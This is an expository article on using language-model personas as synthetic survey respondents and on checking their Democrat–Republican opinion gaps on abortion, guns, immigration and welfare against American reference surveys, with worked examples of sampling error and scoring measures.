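# Checking synthetic political opinion from language models against known party differences in American surveys

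## Synthetic survey respondents and the idea of checking them against known differences

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would, for instance a 58-year-old white woman in Ohio who finished college and considers herself a Republican. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces answers that resemble an opinion poll, a method researchers call silicon sampling. It is appealing largely because it costs less than surveying people. Fewer people respond to surveys than in the past, so pollsters have to approach more of them. Tewari (2026), in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, mentions a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

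Researchers can't tell from synthetic answers alone whether real people would have given them, so they test synthetic samples on questions where they already know how the public divides. In the United States, the best-documented division is between Democrats and Republicans. Surveys have recorded their differences on abortion, guns, immigration and welfare for decades, and synthetic Democrats and Republicans should differ in roughly the same way.

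### From one persona to a party gap

To create a silicon sample, researchers often take each person's answers from a real survey (age, sex, race, education, state, party) and rewrite them as a persona prompt, a short paragraph describing the person the model should answer as. An example on a slide by the survey methodologist Eckman (2025) includes the words "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican" and continues with race, sex, class and age.

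After the persona, the model receives a survey question, such as whether the government should make it harder to buy a gun, make it easier, or leave the rules as they are. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the persona as a standing instruction and the survey question as the user's message. For multiple-choice questions, they limited the reply to one token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step, so there was room only for an option. A script records the reply and sends the next persona.

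When all the personas have answered, the researcher sorts the answers by party. Suppose, with invented figures, that 432 of the 480 Democrats in the sample (90%) and 90 of the 450 Republicans (20%) choose "harder". The party gap is the share among Democrats minus the share among Republicans, here 70 points. This is a synthetic gap because a model produced the answers. The human gap is the same difference in a survey of real people, called the reference survey.

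Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a test of this kind. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the outcome. The firm wrote a paragraph listing the demographic traits and party of each of 1,500 of its own respondents, then had GPT-4o-mini predict each person's answers to three questions: whether they approved of Donald Trump, which party they would vote for in a congressional election, and a new question about housing and zoning. It compared the predictions with the real toplines (the results for the whole population) and with the results for each group.

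The opinions a model gives when it answers as itself are a separate matter. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), for example, looked for political bias in 31 models, whereas a synthetic gap is meant to estimate how Democrats and Republicans differ. A model could lean left in its own answers and still produce a believable Republican, or have no visible leaning and produce a poor one.

### What goes into the persona

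Eckman orders prompts by how much detail they contain, from those with no context about any person, to personas, to prompts with in-depth context. For a comparison of parties, the important step is the one where the prompt first includes party affiliation.

If a persona lists only demographics, the researcher can still sort the answers by the party of the real person it is based on, but the prompt gives the model only age, race, education and state, which predict party loosely. Even a model that perfectly reproduced how each demographic group answers would normally understate the party gap under this design, because a Democrat and a Republican with the same demographics would receive the same prompt.

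Adding party removes that limit. Sun and colleagues used eight traits, including party identification and where the person placed themselves between liberal and conservative. With both in the prompt, some gap is almost sure to appear on a partisan issue, and the open question is whether it is the right size.

The richest personas contain a person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. The result is usually called a *digital twin*, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines as a language model combined with rich information about one individual to mimic that individual's behavior. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, point out that most published twins use either a few demographic questions or surveys and interviews collected for the purpose. Their own twins use the kind of panel data that firms already hold. In a check, a twin's correct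 answer about gun laws shows much less if its profile already contains an answer about background checks for gun buyers.

Researchers also differ in how they choose the traits of simulated respondents. One approach copies real respondents one for one. Sun and colleagues wanted a method for cases where no individual records exist, so they drew each trait at random from its distribution in the population. Drawing traits separately breaks the links between them, so liberal Republicans, for example, appear more often than they do in the real population. When Sun and colleagues simulated a single subgroup, such as Republicans, they drew the other traits from the distributions within that subgroup. This restores each trait's link with party but not the links among the other traits.

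Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing the order in which a model was given facts about respondents could move toplines by ten points or more, even when the facts and the question wording stayed the same.

### Getting an answer out of the model

In the simplest format, used in the gun example, the model returns one option per persona. A second format uses token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it produces one, so if the provider discloses these probabilities, a researcher can see how likely each option was without sampling an answer.

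The way a researcher turns a model's probabilities into survey answers can greatly change the party gap. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for every Democratic persona and 0.4 for every Republican one on a yes-or-no question. Averaging the probabilities within each party gives a gap of 40 points, and randomly drawing one answer per persona according to those probabilities gives about the same gap. But a researcher who always takes the more probable answer records "yes" for every Democrat and "no" for every Republican, which gives a gap of 100 points. The model's temperature setting controls how answers are drawn. At zero, the model always returns its most probable word, and higher values let less probable words through.

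In a third format, the model writes out the probability that the kind of person described would choose each option, such as 70% for "harder", 25% for "leave alone" and 5% for "easier". One request then gives a distribution that would otherwise take many. But the model generates these figures as text, and they may not match the rates at which it would pick each option if it had to choose one.

A fourth method comes from market research. The firm PyMC Labs developed it with Colgate-Palmolive. The model answers in free text, and the method then places the answer on a rating scale according to how closely its meaning resembles a set of reference statements. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, in which the method reproduced people's ranking of what they would buy at about 90% of the consistency that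 people show when they answer twice. That figure is for personal-care products and should not be applied to political questions such as abortion.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the decisions a researcher must make before seeing any result: which model to use, what temperature or reasoning effort to set, how much demographic detail to include, and how to sample from the answer scale. Readers need to know which combination of these choices produced a reported synthetic gap.

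### Where the method came from

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term silicon sampling and reported the first large test of it. The test used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so the figures are out of date, but much of the field still follows its design.

They started from an obvious objection. A model learns from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of Americans. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory, meaning the set of traits in a persona. The share of the population that votes a given way is then

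P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B.

The second factor, P(B), is how common each kind of person is, and the model's version of it is skewed. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the real mix of people in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of the American electorate, by building one "silicon subject" for each human participant. After that substitution, the results depend entirely on the first factor, P(V | B), the model's estimate of how a person of a given kind behaves. A party gap is the average of that factor over Democratic backstories minus its average over Republican ones, so comparing gaps directly tests the part of the method that the correction doesn't change.

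Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups. They asked for repeated evidence on four criteria and deliberately set no numerical thresholds.

1. Social science Turing test: people cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
2. Backward continuity: a reader can infer key traits in the backstory from the answers.
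3. Forward continuity: the answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
4. Pattern correspondence: the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data.

In their first study, GPT-3 played the role of people from an earlier survey who had listed four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans, and it wrote its own lists. The team generated these lists for $29, then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 human and generated lists without knowing which were which. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the list-writer's party, correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of the generated ones, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

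For the second study, the team used the ANES of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Backstories included race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, political interest, church attendance and whether the person discussed politics, as well as state and feelings about the flag when the data included them. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about whom the person had voted for, and the team recorded the probability of each candidate's name. To compare individual votes, they counted any probability above 0.5 for the Republican as a Republican vote.

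| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Correlation of individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 |

The correlation is tetrachoric, a version for pairs of yes-or-no variables. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the 2020 election. The 2020 row has the highest correlation of the three, so GPT-3 sorted voters well, but its overall vote share was the least accurate, at six points too Republican.

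The sorting was also easier than 0.94 suggests, because the backstories included party and ideology. Without a language model, a rule that assigned every Democrat's vote to the Democratic candidate and every Republican's to the Republican would do very well on the same test. GPT-3's votes matched badly only for pure independents, whose votes this rule cannot predict. Argyle and colleagues reasonably noted that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict, but that does not show how much of the result came from the party label.

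In the third, more demanding study, the team gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES and had it generate the twelfth. They then measured the association between each pair of items using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Human and generated values differed by 0.026 on average, and pairs that were weakly associated in the human data were also weakly associated in the generated data. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could use GPT-3 with confidence to explore hypotheses about American politics before paying for human subjects, though they did not expect it to reproduce any particular individual's answers.

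### Synthetic samples in 2026

The practice has since spread far beyond piloting academic studies. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026), who is sceptical of the practice, counts multiple start-ups and hundreds of research papers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* lists polling companies, consulting firms and Fortune 500 companies among the institutions interested in synthetic data, and puts the value of some of the start-ups at around $1 billion.

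Political campaigns are trying simulated focus groups. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote rules for when a party may use them. The team advises against using synthetic voters to find out how people feel about an issue. It sees little risk in using them to brainstorm a message internally, but far too much in using them to decide whether to enter an alliance.

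Some researchers tried to poll the 2026 midterm elections with synthetic respondents. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, tested whether silicon samples can mimic human respondents before an election. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* scored synthetic data on 14 Senate races and found a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 points for same-day polling averages.

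Established survey organizations are more guarded. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* (2026), Pew's head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, says that Pew interviews only real people and has run synthetic respondents only to learn about them. The survey organization NORC has an interest in combining synthetic respondents with panels of real people recruited by random sampling, and a talk on this with a NORC co-author is in the program of the Joint Statistical Meetings, JSM (2026).

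Most of these users want answers that no human survey has yet provided, so they cannot check those answers directly. They can only test the method on questions whose answers are already known and hope that it performs similarly on the new ones.

### The known-groups check

Psychologists have faced a similar difficulty, because they cannot observe an attitude directly to check a questionnaire against it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes ways to test a measure in that situation, including one based on group differences. If an understanding of the attribute implies that two groups should differ on it, researchers can give both groups the test and see whether their scores differ.

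Cronbach and Meehl's example was a scale of attitudes toward the church, which L. L. Thurstone and E. J. Chave had described in 1929 in *The Measurement of Attitude*. Church members and people who stayed away from church scored differently on it. Cronbach and Meehl did not expect the scores to match attendance exactly, because going to church is not the same as thinking well of it, but finding no difference at all would have cast serious doubt on the scale. Later methodologists used the name "known-groups method" for testing a measure by whether it separates groups already known to differ.

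Cronbach and Meehl also warned that test scores should match group membership only coarsely. Too close a match counts against the test, because members of the two groups should overlap. For example, some churchgoers dislike their church, and some Republicans want stricter gun laws. A silicon sample in which almost every Republican gives one answer and almost every Democrat gives the other distinguishes the parties but misrepresents the range of opinion within them. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of a Pew study of digital twins, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

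The method transfers imperfectly to synthetic respondents. Thurstone and Chave's church members had joined their churches independently of the scale, so differences in their scores reflected differences between the people. A synthetic respondent is usually Republican because the researcher put that word in the prompt. Separation between the parties therefore shows that the word changes the model's output in the expected direction. Researchers need further evidence to show that the change reflects what real Republicans think.

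Party is still the natural choice of group for American opinion. It divides people more sharply than sex, age or education on most contested policy questions, and political surveys routinely record it, so a party gap among human respondents is available for almost any issue worth testing. The direction of the gap is rarely in doubt, and the gap is large enough that sampling error seldom hides it. But the differences that surveys measure best are also the ones that newspapers describe most often, and language models are trained on newspaper text.

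If synthetic Democrats and Republicans give the same answers about abortion, or if the difference is reversed, the sample fails the check. The model is ignoring or misreading the persona, or the researcher has made a mistake in the code, and there is little point in asking that sample about anything subtler. A pass shows that the model separates the parties on the issues tested, but this falls well short of measuring opinion, because the model can still get the level of support wrong. Suppose 80% of real Democrats and 30% of real Republicans favor some policy, while the synthetic figures are 65% and 15%. Both gaps are 50 points, but if the parties are the same size, overall support is 55% in the real poll and 40% in the synthetic one, which wrongly puts the policy below a majority.

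How much this matters depends on what the sample is for. Recht asks his students whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecaster can use any model that predicts well, even one that doesn't involve talking to people, and can check the forecast against the election result. Someone who wants to know what Republicans currently think about welfare will never have a result like that to check against, so the known party gap can only be as good a standard as the human surveys behind it.

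## How American surveys measure party gaps on abortion, guns, immigration and welfare

Four surveys are particularly useful for checking a silicon sample: ANES, the General Social Survey (GSS), the Cooperative Election Study (CES) and Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. All four release individual respondents' answers with names removed, so a researcher can turn real respondents into personas and calculate the party gap among them on any question they answered. Commercial pollsters such as Gallup cover the same issues but mostly publish percentages.

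### The four reference surveys

ANES interviews Americans before and after each presidential election. In its *2024 Time Series Study*, 5,521 people answered before the election and 4,964 of them again afterwards. About three-fifths came from a fresh random sample of addresses, and the rest had been in the study since 2016. ANES samples only eligible voters, so it leaves out immigrants who are not citizens. Surveys of all adults include them, so two well-run surveys could differ on immigration for this reason alone.

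NORC has run the GSS since 1972 and now fields it every two years. Wells, Sparkman and Bautista (2026) report in *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* that the main 2024 sample had 3,309 interviews and a 44.6% response rate, which is very high for a survey today. Interviewers used to visit people at home, but the pandemic forced NORC to move the survey online in 2021, and since 2022 the GSS has mixed several formats. Wells and colleagues note that answers about social issues are among those that tend to change when people respond online. If a party gap in the GSS changes between 2018 and 2022, the new format may be part of the reason.

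The Cooperative Election Study is by far the largest of the four, with more than 50,000 respondents in election years. YouGov administers it online. Everyone answers the same first half of the questionnaire, and in the second half university teams each ask their own questions of 1,000 people. The 2024 edition covered 60,000 Americans, and Tufts University's *Trump built his support in 2024 by taking advantage of cracks* reports that the researchers confirmed the votes of over 36,000 of them in official records. Election-year surveys have two waves, one before the vote and one after. For 2025, a single 20-minute questionnaire was planned.

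Despite its size, the CES can have the wrong mix of people, because YouGov draws on volunteers who joined its panel instead of on random addresses. In *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, the polling analyst Morris adjusted the raw 2024 data to match the population on demographics alone. This gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote, compared with 50.7% in the election. When Morris also adjusted for party, including people who lean toward one, Trump's share rose to 49.9%.

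Pew recruits panel members roughly once a year by mailing letters to random addresses, then surveys them repeatedly. In January 2026, 92% of the members it invited took part (8,512 of 9,302). The response rate across all stages, including recruitment, was 3%, because most of the people Pew originally approached never joined the panel or have since left.

Pew weights its results by party, among other things, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample has the right proportion of Democrats and Republicans. This improves the accuracy of overall results much more than that of party gaps, which don't depend on the size of each party. If the Republicans who join panels are more moderate than other Republicans, the gap will be too small even when the sample has the right proportion of Republicans.

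### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

American surveys usually measure party identification in two steps. In an ANES (2024) questionnaire, people first say whether they usually think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican, an independent or something else. Those who choose Democrat or Republican then say whether they are a strong or not very strong supporter, and the others say whether they lean toward either party. The answers form a seven-point scale: strong Democrat, not very strong Democrat, independent leaning Democratic, pure independent, independent leaning Republican, not very strong Republican and strong Republican.

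Researchers have to decide whether to count leaners, people who lean toward a party without identifying with it, as partisans or as independents. According to the 2026 Pew figures that Morris cites, 29% of adults call themselves Democrats and 28% Republicans. Another 19% lean Democratic and 15% lean Republican, and only 10% are pure independents. Pew normally groups leaners with the parties, while Gallup usually counts them as independents.

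Leaners tend to vote for the party they lean toward, but they can differ from its declared supporters in other ways. In *A Year Ahead of the Midterms, Americans’ Dim Views of Both Parties*, Shepard, Cerda and colleagues (2025) asked Democrats who were frustrated with their party what the main reason was. Among those who identified as Democrats, 48% said the party wasn't fighting Trump hard enough, compared with 32% of leaners. These percentages come from only 271 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

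Counting leaners with the parties can change the measured gap even when opinions stay the same. In an invented example, 90% of declared Democrats and 20% of declared Republicans favor a policy, along with 80% of Democratic leaners and 35% of Republican leaners. The gap without leaners is 70 points. Adding leaners in Pew's 2026 proportions lowers the Democratic share to 86% and raises the Republican share to 25%, which narrows the gap to 61 points.

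A synthetic sample should define Democrats and Republicans the same way its reference survey does. If every persona prompt describes a declared Democrat or Republican, but the survey figures include independents who lean toward a party, the synthetic gap may be wider because the two samples represent different people.

Estimates of the number of leaners differ. In Verasight's July 2026 data, Morris found 16% pure independents, compared with Pew's 10%, and correspondingly fewer leaners. Other published splits don't use party. Pew Research Center (2024) divided voters' views on cultural issues by the presidential candidate they supported, which excludes nonvoters and groups anyone who crosses party lines with the other party's voters.

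### The sampling error of a gap

A gap is the difference between two estimates, so it is less certain than either. For a share p measured in a random sample of n people, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n. The variances of the two parties add up, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum:

SE = √[ p_D(1 − p_D)/n_D + p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R ]

With 500 people in each party and shares of 80% and 40%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.00032 + 0.00048), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so a measured gap of 40 points is compatible with a true gap of about 34 to 46 points.

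Party comparisons often rely on samples of several hundred people. If 29% of respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey called themselves Democrats, the sample would include about 960 Democrats, and a question asked of a random half of the sample would reach about 480 of them.

Weighting adds to the error, because a few people with large weights can pull an estimate up or down. Pew's published margins show roughly how much. In the September 2025 survey by Shepard and colleagues, simple random sampling would have given a margin of about 1.7 points for the full sample, and Pew reported 1.9. For Pew's January 2026 survey, the figures are 1.1 and 1.4. Weighting therefore increased the standard error by about 15% in the first survey and 30% in the second. In the example, that raises 2.8 points to 3.2 or 3.7.

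The standard error is smaller when nearly everyone agrees, but the gap is smaller too. With 500 people per party and shares of 90% and 80%, the gap is 10 points and its standard error is 2.2. When the gap is very small, even its direction may be unclear. In a table of Gallup results compiled by Washington University in St. Louis, 88% of Democrats and 91% of Republicans believe in the importance of free speech. A survey with 500 people per party could not reliably establish which party's share is higher.

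### Abortion

Pew offers four answers on abortion: legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most, and illegal in all. It usually combines the first two. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, including leaners, chose one of these two in the January 2026 survey, a gap of 48 points. With around 4,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap would be little more than a point, so the gap is measured precisely.

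The party gap on abortion is fairly new. In the General Social Survey (GSS) of the 1970s, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about abortion, and Republicans were often slightly more likely to support legal access. Many of the Catholics and white Southerners who opposed abortion were Democrats at the time. The parties' national leaders moved apart over the following decades, and their voters gradually did too, partly by changing their views and partly by changing parties.

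In 2007, 63% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in Pew's data wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, a gap of 24 points. By 2026, the gap had doubled to 48 points, as support rose by 21 points among Democrats and fell by 3 among Republicans. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality*, describe it as the widest since Pew began measuring the difference nearly 20 years ago. Between 2024 and 2026, however, Republican support fell from 41% to 36%, while Democratic opinion was more stable.

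None of this is visible in the topline. Overall, 60% of Americans supported legal abortion in 1995, and 60% did in 2026.

Other abortion questions produce different gaps. Gallup asks people whether they consider themselves pro-choice or pro-life. In May 2024, according to WashU, 86% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans said pro-choice, a gap of 63 points, which is 15 more than Pew's. The two figures come from different years and probably treat leaners differently, but the questions also measure different things. Someone who calls themselves pro-life may still want abortion to be legal in most cases. ANES has long asked people to choose among four positions, from never permitting abortion to always permitting it as a personal choice. The middle positions permit it in certain circumstances, such as rape.

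The gap can also depend on which answer the researcher counts. When Pew asked whether medication abortion should be legal in the respondent's state, it offered "not sure" as an option. Hartig and colleagues found that 76% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said legal, a gap of 41 points, while 10% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans said illegal, a gap of 33. The Republican share saying illegal has risen by 11 points since 2024, mostly because fewer are unsure. A researcher who tracked only "legal" would have missed this change, because the Republican share giving that answer has held roughly steady.

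Some questions have a graded scale. Pew Research Center (2026) asked half its sample how well a statement described their views, with five answers from "extremely well" to "not at all well." The statement was that the decision about an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman. Hartig and colleagues combine the top two answers, which gives a party gap of 36 points among women (74% and 38%) and 45 among men (70% and 25%). A third of Americans said that both this statement and the other side's best-known position, that an embryo is a person with rights, described their views at least somewhat well.

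The General Social Survey (GSS) is the better source for a narrow party gap on abortion. It asks whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in each of several circumstances. Large majorities of both parties have long said yes when the pregnancy seriously endangers her health. The parties differ much more when she simply does not want the child.

### Guns

Gallup asks whether laws on the sale of firearms should be stricter, less strict or the same as now. FOX 5 DC's *Poll* reports that 89% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 25% of Republicans wanted stricter laws in October 2024, a gap of 64 points between Democrats and Republicans. For years, Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to want stricter laws. Gallup's figure for Democrats has ranged from 85% to 94% since 2017, and its low for Republicans was 22%, in 2020. Among Republicans in 2024, 59% wanted the laws kept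 as they were and only 15% wanted them less strict.

In an August 2026 Rasmussen poll, 79% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans wanted stricter gun control laws, a gap of 50 points. This figure is more recent but comes from a weaker source, a gun-rights group's press release carried by The Shooting Wire (2026).

On specific policies, the parties are sometimes much closer. In APM Research Lab's *Poll* (2023), over 90% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported universal background checks, a gap of little more than 10 points. In the same survey, 90% of Democrats supported banning assault weapons (MPR News, 2023) and 59% of Republicans opposed it (APM Research Lab, 2023), which leaves at most 41% of Republicans in favor and a gap of at least 49 points. The gap on licensing gun owners fell in between, with over 90% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in support.

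When a report gives no party figures, a very high or very low overall percentage can still limit how large the party gap could be. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of specific gun policy proposals* (2023) found that 88% of adults favored preventing people with mental illness from buying guns. Even if the remaining 12% were all Republicans or Republican leaners, they would make up only about 28% of that group, based on Pew's 2026 party shares. The party gap on this proposal therefore cannot be much above 28 points, and it is probably far smaller. But the 64% support for an assault-style weapons ban in the same survey is compatible with almost any party gap.

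Estimates of support for an assault weapons ban vary a good deal from survey to survey. Stanford Public Pulse's *Assault Weapons and High-Capacity Magazines* reviewed 25 questions from 19 national surveys conducted between 2022 and 2024 and found support ranging from 47% to 65%. Support was near the bottom of that range for questions about "assault weapons" and at the top for one about "assault-style weapons". The surveys also differed in date and population, so the review could not attribute the spread to the wording. Newport, Neman and Fufunan (2026), in *Gun Policy*, find more consistent majorities for background checks.

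The polls also disagree on the party figures. In an Emerson poll covered by Insider NJ's *Emerson National Poll*, 68% of Democrats supported an assault weapons ban, 22 points below the APM result. Emerson's respondents may have had an easier way to avoid taking sides. On a related question about large magazines, 55% were in favor and 27% against, leaving 18% who took neither side. Whatever the reason for the gap, it would be hard to say whether a synthetic sample with 80% of Democrats in favor of a ban was too high or too low.

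### Immigration

Gallup's standard question is whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level. In WashU's table, which appears to use figures from around 2024, 41% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans wanted the present level, a gap of 36 points. This gap is a poor measure of party division because people who reject the middle answer may want either more immigration or less, so two parties could have the same share in the middle and still want opposite things. The share wanting a decrease is more informative for checking a synthetic sample.

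Answers about immigrants already in the country are very sensitive to wording. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) describes a March 2026 poll in which 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, while 45% supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. A researcher who asked a model about amnesty and compared its answers with a human survey about a path to citizenship could find a 31-point error caused entirely by the difference in wording.

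The path to citizenship is also the question most likely to show a narrower gap. In Verasight's 2026 data, Republicans and Republican leaners are about 41% of adults. Even if everyone else supported the policy, about two-fifths of this group would have to support it for the total to reach 76%. The real share is probably higher, since some Democrats and independents will have said no. This does not show that the gap is as small as the one on background checks.

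### Welfare

The GSS has a long series of questions on whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) describes the experiments that the GSS has run on these questions since 1984. Some respondents hear one name for a spending area and others hear a different name in an otherwise identical question. The best-known experiment compares "welfare" with "assistance to the poor".

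Americans answer very differently when asked about "welfare" than when asked about "assistance to the poor". AP-NORC (2020) found that half thought the country spent too much on welfare, while six in ten thought it spent too little on assistance to the poor. Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, repeated the experiment with 1,590 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They scored "too much" as 1, "about right" as 0 and "too little" as −1. The word "welfare" raised the average by 0.27, equivalent to 27 in every 100 people moving one step toward "too much". The effect was much stronger among people who scored high on a standard set of questions about racial resentment.

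Some of this difference may reflect real opinions rather than wording bias. Albertson and Jessee cite an argument by Huber and Paris that people think of different programs when they hear the two terms. If so, someone can consistently want less of one and more of the other.

Question wording changes the party gap only if it affects the two parties differently. If asking about "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" raised the share saying "too much" by 30 points in both parties, the topline would rise sharply but the gap would stay the same. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that 10% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans say the country spends too much on assistance to the poor, and that 35% and 60% say so about welfare. The wording then adds 25 points among Democrats and 35 among Republicans, widening the gap from 15 points to 25.

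Evidence suggests that the party gap among real respondents is wider when a question says "welfare" than when it says "assistance to the poor", but the published findings don't show by how many points. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) analyzed 20,783 GSS responses from 1986 to 2010 to find the groups in which the wording effect was weakest. The effect remained significant even in the least affected fifth of respondents. Democrats and Republicans each make up more than a fifth of the GSS, so the wording should matter within both parties. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) cites an analysis by Green and Kern in which the effect was stronger among Republicans.

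Replacing "welfare" with "assistance" made no significant difference in the June 2024 poll behind YouGov's *Majorities of Republicans say immigrants and refugees receive too much government welfare*, possibly because the questions named the recipients. When asked about welfare for the poor, 56% of people said that the government did not provide enough, and 67% said so about welfare for veterans. But 45% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said that immigrants received too much. A party gap on "welfare" may depend heavily on whom respondents picture receiving it.

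Welfare is the least well documented of the four issues. The clearest party difference in the AP-NORC report is on a related question, whether the government should reduce income differences. Sixty percent of Democrats said it should, compared with 24% of Republicans.

### How far the surveys agree

The table gives the main figures in percent, with the gap in percentage points.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Year | Source |
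|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion legal in all or most cases | 84 | 36 | 48 | 2026 | Hartig and colleagues |
| Medication abortion legal in own state | 76 | 35 | 41 | 2026 | Hartig and colleagues |
| Considers self "pro-choice" | 86 | 23 | 63 | 2024 | WashU, from Gallup |
| Stricter laws on gun sales | 89 | 25 | 64 | 2024 | FOX 5 DC, from Gallup |
| Stricter gun control laws | 79 | 29 | 50 | 2026 | The Shooting Wire, from Rasmussen |
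| Assault weapons ban | 90 | at most 41 | at least 49 | 2023 | MPR News and APM Research Lab |
| Universal background checks | over 90 | 80 | over 10 | 2023 | APM Research Lab |
| Immigration at its present level | 41 | 5 | 36 | about 2024 | WashU, from Gallup |
| Government should reduce income differences | 60 | 24 | 36 | 2020 | AP-NORC |

The direction of the party difference is well established for every row, but its size is well established for fewer of them. Pew's abortion question has a large sample, fixed wording and a party trend going back to 2007. Gallup's question on gun sales has a similarly steady record. For immigration and welfare, a small change in wording can change the overall result by tens of percentage points, and the party figures are older or come from a related question.

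Sampling error accounts for some of the disagreement between surveys. If two surveys each had 500 people per party and shares near 80% and 40%, the party gap in each would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and the difference between the two gaps would have one of about 4. The gaps could differ by 8 points even if the surveys were otherwise identical. Gallup's and Rasmussen's gaps on stricter gun laws differ by more than that, at 14 points. But Rasmussen surveyed voters and asked a different question, and the surveys were almost two years apart, so there is no way to tell how much each difference contributed.

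A reference for a synthetic gap is therefore better given as a range. The range can be as narrow as sampling error allows if the model answers exactly the same question as the human respondents, for the same year and with the same definition of party. It has to be much wider if the researcher only wants to know whether the model gets "the party gap on guns" right. For example, a synthetic gap of 57 points on stricter gun laws would be 7 points too small by Gallup's figures and 7 points too large by Rasmussen's.

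## Measures for comparing a synthetic party gap with a human one

Once researchers have a reference survey, they still have to decide how to score the synthetic gaps against it. A model can get a perfect score on one common measure and a poor one on another, as in this invented example with four issues:

| Issue | Human gap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 45 | 70 | 22.5 |
| Guns | 50 | 75 | 25 |
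| Immigration | 40 | 65 | 20 |
| Welfare | 30 | 55 | 15 |

Model A adds 25 points to every human gap, and model B halves every one.

In the formulas below, D and R are the percentages of real Democrats and Republicans who choose a given answer, and D′ and R′ are the corresponding synthetic percentages. The human gap is H = D − R, and the synthetic gap is S = D′ − R′. The measures are listed roughly from weakest to strictest.

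### Direction and rank order

The easiest test to pass is whether S has the same sign as H. Models A and B pass it on all four issues, but so would a model with a gap of 2 points or 98 points on every issue.

The answer format can reverse the direction of a synthetic party gap, as can a misread persona or a coding mistake. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared simulated and real averages for 30 countries in the European Social Survey. On most questions whose number scale ran against the direction of the question, the model ranked the countries backwards. Naming the two ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. A researcher who finds a reversed party gap should therefore check the format before concluding that the model misunderstands the parties.

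A slightly harder test is whether the model ranks the issues correctly by the size of their gaps. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between an issue's rank in the human data and its rank in the synthetic data, and n is the number of issues. Guns rank first in both models' data, followed by abortion, immigration and welfare, as in the human data, so both models score a perfect 1.

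If a model swapped the order of abortion and immigration, its score would fall to 0.8. But the human gaps on those issues are only five points apart, and their order could easily reverse in a second human survey. The model would lose 0.2 points for what may be sampling error in the reference survey.

### Correlation, slope and intercept

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the gaps themselves instead of their ranks:

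r = Σ(H − H̄)(S − S̄) / √[Σ(H − H̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²]

H̄ and S̄ are the average gaps. Subtracting the averages cancels any constant a model adds to every gap, and dividing by the spread cancels any factor by which it multiplies every gap. Models A and B therefore both correlate perfectly with the human gaps, even though both get every gap wrong.

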